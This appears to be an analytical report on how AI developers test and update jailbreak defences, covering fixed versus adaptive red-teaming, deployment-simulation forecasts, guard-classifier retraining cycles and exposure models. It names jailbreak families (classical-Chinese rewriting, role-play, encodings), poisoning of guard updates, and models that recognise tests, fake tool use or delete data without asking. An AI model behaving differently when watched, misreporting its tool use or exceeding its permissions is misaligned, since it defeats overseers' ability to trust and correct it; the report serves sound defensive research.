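Developers now use adaptive and fixed tests together. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report on the model of that name, says the company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Nobody can reliably convert that figure into expert hours or dollars of attacker effort. For the next model, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes retesting jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks. The company also still publishes fixed-set scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To the extent that the set contains jailbreaks OpenAI knew about when it trained Astra, the increase measures repairs to known weaknesses, which is useful but doesn't show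 how long Astra will withstand someone looking for new ones.

### Do the strongest attackers matter most?

One objection is that an attacker with unlimited time and computing power resembles real users no better than a list of old prompts does. Anthropic's challenge supports this. Of the 13,960 people who tried to break the system, only 339 passed even one question. Those 339 spent about 11 hours each on average, while the others spent roughly half an hour each, based on Anthropic's estimate of the total time. If most real attackers are like the people who failed, a test that every defence fails will hide differences between defences that matter a lot in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

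For rare and severe misuse, though, the few strong attackers can do more harm than all the others combined. Suppose one update would prevent 400 minor successful attacks a year, each doing one unit of harm, and another would prevent one serious successful attack every ten years. The second update is better if the serious attack would do more than 4,000 units of harm. A biological attack seems likely to pass that threshold easily. But a benchmark of common attacks would almost certainly favour the first update, because it would include few or none of the attacks that the second one stops.

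A defence that strong attackers can partly break may still prevent severe harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without scientific training would need correct, detailed answers at many steps in a row. Their best bounty participant got such answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. The researchers offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration. Assuming independence favours the defence, since a technique that gets one answer will often get the next.

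The objection also treats skilled and unskilled attackers as separate groups, when the unskilled can copy from the skilled. Many of the people who failed at Anthropic's challenge could presumably have used the winning jailbreak if its inventors had posted it. Ordinary attackers' success therefore depends partly on what the best attackers find, how quickly it spreads and how quickly the developer blocks it. If developers usually block a new jailbreak before many people have copied it, tests with ordinary attackers will be the better guide to most misuse. If they are usually too slow, the time an expert needs to find the first jailbreak matters more. Anthropic's challenge couldn't help show which is more common, because the company deliberately left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week.

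## How well have pre-release tests predicted behaviour after release?

For four successive models in the GPT-5 series, OpenAI has published both pre-release test scores and rates of misbehaviour in real use, the kind of record illustrated by the made-up table of eight updates. Most of this misbehaviour happens without a determined attacker, so the data are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. But they do test the common practice of judging a new version by its score on a fixed set of difficult prompts.

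Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared that practice with deployment simulation. They work at OpenAI and were testing their own method, but they published several results that count against it.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
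2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer doesn't yet track.
4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs in the replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

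The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out conversations from business accounts, conversations through the programming interface that other companies build on, and conversations with attached files.

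The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. A version of GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

The team first registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

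### The direction of change

OpenAI's standard test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI uses the scores for launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so the three model changes give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the category's rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The standard test correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of the 13, about as often as chance would, and deployment simulation did so in 12.

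Three of the standard test's six misses were on extremist content, where every model scored 0% unsafe and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That seems fair, since tied scores can't help anyone choose between models. Without extremism, the standard test was right in 7 cases out of 10 and simulation in 9. The two methods disagreed in only two of those 10 cases, both about violent wrongdoing (complying with requests for help with violent crime). This is probably the category closest to what a jailbreak benchmark measures.

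| Model | Unsafe answers on the standard test | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Rate forecast by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The test score and the real rate moved in opposite directions at every release. A developer who used the test to choose the version least likely to help with violence would have picked GPT-5, which had the highest real rate of the four. This may be because the prompts that defeated earlier models are a small, unusual part of what people ask, so a model can get worse on those and better on the rest. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of two of the three changes, but its forecast for GPT-5.2 was a quarter of the real rate.

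The standard test did better for most other categories. For hate, it correctly predicted the direction of change at all three releases but overestimated the size of one change. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the unsafe share on the test fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real use roughly halved.

The contrast between 7 and 12 out of 13 is also less reliable than it looks, because the record covers only three updates. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories, and the standard test predicted a fall in all but extremism. Nine predictions in the same direction for a single update provide much less evidence than nine independent predictions.

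The cut-off of 1.5 is based on how much the real rate will change, which a developer doesn't know before release. The developer knows only how large a change the test forecasts. If the cut-off is applied to the forecast change instead, simulation got the direction right in 10 of 12 cases and the standard test in 13 of 17 (calculated here from the published rates, which are rounded). Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times. Simulation was still more accurate, but by a much smaller margin than the headline comparison suggests.

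### From test scores to rates

The standard test's scores don't estimate real rates directly. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the test's harassment prompts, but the graders found harassment in only 0.06% of its real replies. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so this is no surprise. To get a forecast from the scores, Williams and colleagues assumed that for each category

log(real rate) = α × log(test score) + β

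They estimated α and β by least squares from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's score into the fitted equation. They replaced each share K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1) because zero has no logarithm.

Three models are very few for fitting a line with two parameters. For violent wrongdoing, the fitted α is about −0.6 (calculated here from the table above), so the formula predicts a lower real rate when the test score is worse. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the standard test. The formula forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies and simulation forecast 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4.

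Simulation gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories, and a test of the average advantage gave p = 0.047. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the standard test's forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The simulation forecasts registered before release gave p = 0.13.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The researchers also compared simulation with a forecast that needs no testing at all, which is that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as it was with the last one. They scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood,

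loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of replies and K the number that the grader marked. A lower loss means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising.

Over the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, simulation did no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Simulation did better in an earlier version of the analysis, partly because a data-entry error made the assumption of no change look worse by putting the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

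The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. A forecaster could achieve much of that correlation just by knowing that fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for forecasts from simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the previous model's rates (calculated here from the published tables). The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

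Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better when rates changed substantially. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Choosing categories by how much they changed favours simulation, however, because the no-change forecast is then wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every case. Simulation can still predict a large change, which the previous rate can never do, but it sometimes predicts one where little has changed.

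Simulation can also miss a large change. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate with GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. Simulation forecast that it would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the replay. The full error is the product of two ratios:

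forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old traffic ÷ rate on new traffic) × (rate on new traffic ÷ real rate)

The first ratio on the right compares two replays and measures the effect of the change in traffic. The second measures the effect of the replay environment. If one is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel and the forecast is accurate by luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. Tools are harder to imitate, because a web search may return different results today than it did last month.

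This result applies to ordinary users, whose requests probably change little when a new model is released. Attackers adapt, so changes in their requests could easily be the larger source of error when predicting attacks.

Real rates also change when the model stays the same. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Such variation makes before-and-after comparisons of an update even less reliable. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent traffic.

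### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish these forecasts, but it says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation so much since then. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with the newer simulation, the median errors were 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These replay results are an improvement, but they don't test a forecast for a new model.

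One forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have come true. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks and found that the new model more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring found increases of similar size. OpenAI warns that internal use differs from customers' use, so the forecast may not hold for the public product.

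For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for such actions in 54,218 replayed internal tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether it predicts a similar drop among customers depends partly on whether Astra behaved in the replayed tasks as it would in real ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It can make a pre-release score misleading, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is if it behaves carelessly when it detects that nothing real is at stake.

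Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing full transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking it to classify each one. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model.

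A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found these in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from tests of scheming and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model was more common, appearing in 62% to 76% of transcripts from those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

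This comparison didn't include jailbreak benchmarks. Models can probably recognise a bare request for a dangerous recipe, or a famous jailbreak template, as a test at least as easily as they can an exam question. But evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the standard test's poor record of predicting direction, because that test's prompts come from real conversations. Evaluation awareness should also matter less for a small guard classifier that doesn't reason about where its input came from.

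The advantage of realistic traffic may be shrinking. When OpenAI replayed the internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had 57% fewer of the serious flags than Sol when OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness. That check can't detect cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found test awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's transcripts in its own tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weren't substantial evidence of how well the model was aligned.

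METR (2026), which also evaluates models for their developers, would worry if a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model might merely have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that outsiders can't settle this with ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Part of METR's own evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol came from incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its employees' use of the model.

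### Public conversations as substitute traffic

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, using the models for free and agreeing to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category in 63.9% of comparisons.

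In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real-world rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but far too coarse to compare two similar updates. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that they linked to agents and tool use than for the rest. WildChat conversations are mostly short and rarely involve tools, so these behaviours have little chance to appear in them.

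WildChat could still help outsiders check a developer's claims about ordinary chat, but it seems a poor source for testing defences against prompt injection, which usually depends on tools.

### Attackers in past traffic

All these forecasts concern undesired behaviour in ordinary traffic. The developer used its own graders to produce both the forecast rates and the real ones, so a successful forecast shows that the developer can predict what its graders will mark as undesired. If the graders miss a kind of harm, neither rate will include it.

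Past traffic contains few examples of any rare attack, and presumably none from attack families not yet invented. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Even the automated audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies, and that figure assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears ten times.

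The sampling probably makes attackers even rarer in the data. People who plan misuse have a reason to opt out of data sharing, and those who automate their attacks are likely to use the programming interface, which the study left out.

The attacks that do appear in the sample were aimed at the old model, as were the bounty prompts that Anthropic replayed against its revised guard. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting ordinary behaviour. Single replies should be a worse approximation when attackers adapt.

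A developer can use simulation to find out whether a new version will give more bad answers to ordinary users. The same method could also forecast over-refusal, which occurs often enough in ordinary traffic to measure. OpenAI doesn't present simulation as a substitute for adversarial testing.

### Evidence from real attacks

For attacks, the evidence that developers usually publish doesn't include a real success rate to compare with the pre-release score.

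Misuse reports cover only the attacks a developer caught, and counts of blocked requests are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they also inconvenience harmless users. The increase could come from better detection, more attacks, more false alarms or a mix of these.

Real conversations can reveal failures that no test was designed to find. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find misbehaviour from how users respond to it. This should work well when the failure harms the user, such as when a model invents a source. It probably works badly for jailbreaks, because users who get forbidden help have no reason to complain. Prompt injection falls between the two, because victims would object if they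 noticed it but may never notice.

Bug bounties give attackers a reason to report their successes. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a $25,000 bounty that OpenAI opened in April 2026 for the first universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. The bounty covered only the model's desktop coding application and accepted only applicants with relevant experience. Such a bounty can show that a jailbreak exists and roughly how long people took to find it, but not how often ordinary attackers succeed. Anyone who values a working jailbreak at more than the prize also has little reason to report it.

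An excellent score on known prompt injections can fail to carry over to a second test, though in this example the second test was also done in a laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol's system card reports a perfect score of 1.000, after rounding, on OpenAI's test of known injections through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The security company Gray Swan later tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 8.5% for Astra. Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between the two tests, because 27.0% over 15 attempts would mean about 2% for each if attempts were independent. But 2% is still far more than a score of 1.000 would suggest. OpenAI has since retired its connector test because recent models score too close to the maximum.

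Astra was the more robust model against both OpenAI's newer automated attacks and Gray Swan's collection, so the direction of change was the same in both results. Together they are better evidence than either alone, but none of these attacks came from criminals targeting customers.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra have another problem, which also affects the standard test discussed above. OpenAI generated the prompts with models instructed to break earlier versions of GPT, which puts those versions at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a different 1% of prompts. If the tester keeps only the prompts that defeat the old model, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on none. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were to be expected. It also took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training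 data. This helps to show whether Astra's defences work on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair.

A developer could better check whether its laboratory tests predict real use by publishing a forecast before each bounty. It might predict that invited experts will need between 50 and 200 hours to find the first universal jailbreak, then report how long they took. If it kept the task and rules the same for several releases, outsiders could see whether versions with better laboratory scores also took longer to jailbreak. The results would still come from people attacking for a prize, but those people could invent techniques the developer had never tested.

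## How are defences updated when a new attack appears?

When a new kind of jailbreak gets past a released system, retraining the underlying model to refuse it may take months. The developer can retrain a guard classifier, which is smaller, within days or even hours. The usual cycle has seven steps:

1. Notice that an attack has succeeded.
2. Confirm that it works and is serious enough to act on.
3. Generate more examples of it.
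4. Retrain or adjust the guard.
5. Reset the threshold, the score above which the guard blocks a request.
6. Retest the guard.
7. Release it.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guard classifier, has published timings for most of these steps. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the largely automated system that Sangfor has used to update its classifier since April 2026. For each new threat, staff spend about two hours confirming it and collecting examples. SESG then generates about 4,000 training examples (5 hours), checks them (3 hours) and trains a new version (6 hours). The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

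The 16 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the attack or the review before release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives longer times for the company's own guards. Adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, and responding to an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness takes weeks to months.

### Noticing and confirming an attack

Anthropic looks for successful attacks in several ways. Stronger classifiers recheck conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. A bounty programme pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. Government testers also report attacks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions a universal jailbreak that the testers' automated system produced and Anthropic then used to improve its defences.

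A guard could also flag prompts that look unlike its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small guard that does this and tested it on 1,050 prompts from ten types of jailbreak. It flagged 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. But its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, so a long or encoded jailbreak was bound to stand out. In real traffic, a harmless pasted contract or page of code might stand out just as much.

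The method also misses harmful requests that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's new threats, it didn't react at all to two of them, misinformation about territory and misinformation about physical harm. SESG tries to catch such cases by grouping conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the guard's training data. It passes a group to staff only once the group has 30 conversations. If a new kind of misuse turns up three times a day, reaching 30 takes ten days, compared with 16 hours for the update itself.

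Another approach detects attacks by their effect. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) take prompts that drew a harmful answer and automatically check whether the same technique also works for ten other harmful requests. If it does, the system has confirmed a universal jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while a regularly retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the method found some unfamiliar attacks that the classifier missed. It depends on another classifier to recognise the original harmful answer.

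Someone still has to decide whether the attack is worth an update. Anthropic points out that developers have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. If staff dismiss a serious attack, the gap stays open, and if they mistake a harmless request for an attack, the guard will learn to block it.

### Learning from a few examples

The idea of training a guard on machine-written variants of a newly observed attack comes largely from *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 study by Peng, Michael and colleagues. They argued that since no defence stops every jailbreak, developers should prepare to block each new kind quickly. For each of six attack strategies, they gave the defence a few successful examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, applying the same technique to other harmful requests.

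The researchers compared five ways of using these prompts to protect three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B):

- retraining the guard on them;
- writing text patterns that match them;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the guard the most similar known attacks each time it judges a request;
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

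Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Over both test sets combined, about 12% of attacks succeeded after training the guard only on the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% after adding machine-generated prompts. Text patterns also worked well on the same strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained guard did.

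Every variant tested for the 93.6% figure used a strategy that the guard had already seen, with a change such as a different encoding or a different story around the request. The figure therefore doesn't measure protection against new attack families. The study didn't test the guard against held-out families or against attackers who adapted to the updated guard.

AdaptiveGuard also learns an attack technique after seeing examples of it. Yang and colleagues fed the guard one flagged prompt at a time, updated it, and tested it on 50 other prompts of the same type. It reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). It was slowest to learn an attack that used an encoding and one that used translation into a less common language. The guard started afresh for each of the ten attacks, so the results don't show how fast it would learn ten in a row.

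Machine-generated examples introduce errors. Peng and colleagues show a generated prompt that was meant to request a weapon but instead requested a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training a guard on that prompt with the label "jailbreak" teaches it to block a reasonable question. SESG checks every label, and about half of each batch is harmless examples, many of them similar to the harmful ones. These measures can't compensate for a generator that is bad at the attack technique. SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language that its generating models handled poorly, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

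A guard can sometimes be updated without new labels from people. Piet and colleagues trained a guard on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and left it unchanged for the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained a guard every week on labels it had produced itself. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the unchanged guard, and did as well as a guard retrained every week on correct labels.

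That worked because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a website. If a completely new technique got past the guard, the guard would label those prompts harmless and then train on the wrong labels. With weekly retraining, an attack that appears on a random day is also in use for three and a half days on average before the next update.

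A few researchers avoid retraining. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that stores the pattern of internal activity each attack produces in a model and compares new prompts with the stored patterns.

### Resetting the threshold and retesting

After a guard is retrained, the same threshold may block many more or many fewer requests. Peng and colleagues therefore reset the threshold so that the retrained system refused the same share of prompts as the old one. This prevents a guard from looking better just because it has become stricter. But they set the threshold on training data, and took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat. Refusals rose only slightly in the test, which they attribute partly to the guard having learned what WildChat prompts look like. Refusals might rise more at a law firm or a hospital,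 where prompts look different.

SESG decides automatically whether a new version is ready for deployment. Its measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The new version passes if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new training data. In all other cases, SESG runs corrective training, which puts extra weight on the examples the guard still gets wrong.

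The published results cover six of the 15 threats. Three are jailbreak techniques and three are harmful topics that the guard had never learned to block. The table shows the guard's F1 on each threat just before and after the update that addressed it.

| New threat, in order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 |
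| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 |

A developer could not have told from the guard's high scores on known threats that it would do worse on the next one. After the role-play update, the guard scored above 96 on all five threats it had learned, but 68.7 on the sixth. The researchers picked these threats because guards handled them badly, so low scores before the updates are expected, and the guard might have scored higher on a randomly chosen new attack.

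In the same round, corrective training raised the guard's score on all five known threats, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points, but lowered its score on mathematical notation, which it hadn't yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7. Anyone comparing the versions from before and after this training on known threats would have picked the later one, which was weaker against the next attack. This may not be typical, because corrective training in the first round raised the score on one unlearned threat by about 2 points.

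Ming and colleagues, several of whom work at Sangfor, ran the whole evaluation. They chose the threats and built the main test sets from Sangfor's traffic. They also rebuilt three published attacks as a check. On two of these, Qwen3Guard-8B, which had received no updates, scored within about a point of Sangfor's final version (96.9 against 97.1, and 91.4 against 92.4). The advantage of constant updating looks smaller on some public attacks than on the threats Sangfor selected. The test sets are public, so outsiders can repeat part of the comparison.

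### Damage that a test on the new attack would miss

Training on a new attack can make a guard worse at stopping old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, SESG retrains the base model at each update on the examples it has kept from every round. This seems to work, since the score on classical Chinese attacks was 96.7 after the update that covered them and 96.2 five updates later. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored slightly higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

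SESG's release rule allows larger losses than these results show. It compares each version only with the one before, so a guard could lose 5 points on the same threat at every release and still pass, losing 30 points over six releases. Comparing each candidate with the best score of any earlier version would prevent this slow decline. The rule also leaves out the general benchmarks, one of which fell by 4 points in the gambling update before partly recovering.

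Yang and colleagues trained a single copy of their guard on all ten attacks, one after another, and it blocked 100% of test prompts on average. They conclude that it remembers earlier attacks. But they tested each attack straight after the guard had learned it, so the result doesn't show whether the guard could still stop the first attack after learning the tenth.

An update can also make the guard block more harmless requests. The tests on those ten attacks couldn't detect this, because they contained only harmful prompts. To check for damage elsewhere, the researchers used 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful. Updates that changed only a small part of the guard left its F1 at 85%, while retraining the whole guard gave 80%. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the class to detect, a guard that blocked all 954 would also score 80%:

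(2 × 640) / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 0.80

The fully retrained guard may therefore have learned to block almost everything. Readers can't rule this out because the published figures don't show the false alarm rate separately.

A similar problem was hard to see in Sangfor's F1 scores. The original guard scored 84 on role-play, catching 97% of the harmful prompts but also blocking 67% of the harmless ones. On a test set with the same mix, a guard could catch every harmful prompt, wrongly block about a fifth of the harmless ones and still reach the 95 needed for release (calculated here from the published rates). The version trained on role-play wrongly blocked only 1.7% of harmless prompts, so the weakness in the release rule did no harm in this case, but a separate limit on false alarms would be safer.

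Attackers may also tamper with the update itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who can influence the training data for these updates can make the guard block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, even though this slows the update cycle.

### How long a system stays exposed

A simple model shows how much the speed of the cycle matters. Suppose a new attack family that beats the guard appears every T days on average, at random times, and the developer needs L days from its first use to release an update that stops it. On average, L/T families will be open at any moment. The share of time during which at least one is open is

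1 − e^(−L/T)

If new families arrived at regular intervals instead, the share would be L/T, up to a maximum of 100%.

Sangfor had to deal with 15 threats in about two months. If topics the guard had never learned count as families, T was about 4 days. The table uses this value and two fixing times, one close to SESG's and one within the range for work by hand.

| Days to notice | Days to fix | Average number of open families | Share of time exposed |
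|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.75 | 94% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.25 | 96% |

If the developer notices every attack at once, the faster fix cuts the time the system is exposed by more than half. If noticing takes ten days, the system is exposed nearly all the time with either fix, and the faster one lowers the average number of open families by only 15%. A developer in that position would gain more from better monitoring than from faster training.

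The model assumes that the developer can work on several threats at once. Sangfor's staff could deal with only three or four a month by hand, while seven or eight arrived. After two months at that pace, at least seven of the 15 would still have been open, however few hours each one took. Being able to handle more threats probably helped Sangfor more than the time saved on each one.

Shortening the update cycle can also protect users more than improving a defence's score on old attacks. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with known techniques, and an update lowers their success rate from 2% to 1%. That prevents 10 successes a day. Suppose each open attack family, meaning one not yet patched, draws 100 attempts a day, half of which succeed. If a new family appears every 4 days, shortening the cycle from five days to three reduces the average number of open families by 0.5 and prevents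 25 successes a day. If a new family appears only every 40 days, the faster cycle prevents 2.5 a day, fewer than the update with the better score. To choose between the two, a developer needs to estimate how often new families arrive, which no benchmark measures.

The example assumes a steady number of attempts on each open family, but in practice attempts probably increase as a jailbreak spreads. If daily attempts grow in proportion to the time since the jailbreak's first use, the total before the fix grows with the square of L. Halving L then prevents three quarters of the attempts, compared with half in the example.

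Fixing a defence quickly helps much less when a single successful attack can do great damage. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own in such cases, and suggest that it suits misuse that needs long, repeated help from the model. Similarly, Anthropic expects an attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A fix within ten days could interrupt such a project if the attacker didn't already have the most important answers.

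The model also assumes that each update blocks every attack in the family it targets and breaks nothing else. This is less likely to hold if a developer skips retests to shorten the update cycle, and the developer might then have to withdraw the update.

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer notices every attack. If the developer never notices one attack family in ten, and T is 4 days, an unnoticed family will appear every 40 days on average, or about nine in a year. These families will stay open however fast the developer retrains, unless an update for another attack happens to stop them too. The developer's records won't include them, so estimates based on those records will be too long for T and too short for L, and the system will seem less exposed than it is.

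## How do developers decide which update to ship?

After a retrained guard passes its tests, someone still has to decide whether it should replace the version in use. Developers publish much more about their tests than about how they weigh the results.

OpenAI lists its tests in its system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers fixed jailbreak prompts, multi-turn attacks, prompt injection, deployment simulation and evaluations by outside organisations. Updates to existing models get some of the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published for an October update, has sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI calls its retests of old jailbreaks regression tests. A separate alignment evaluation can block a model even from internal use.

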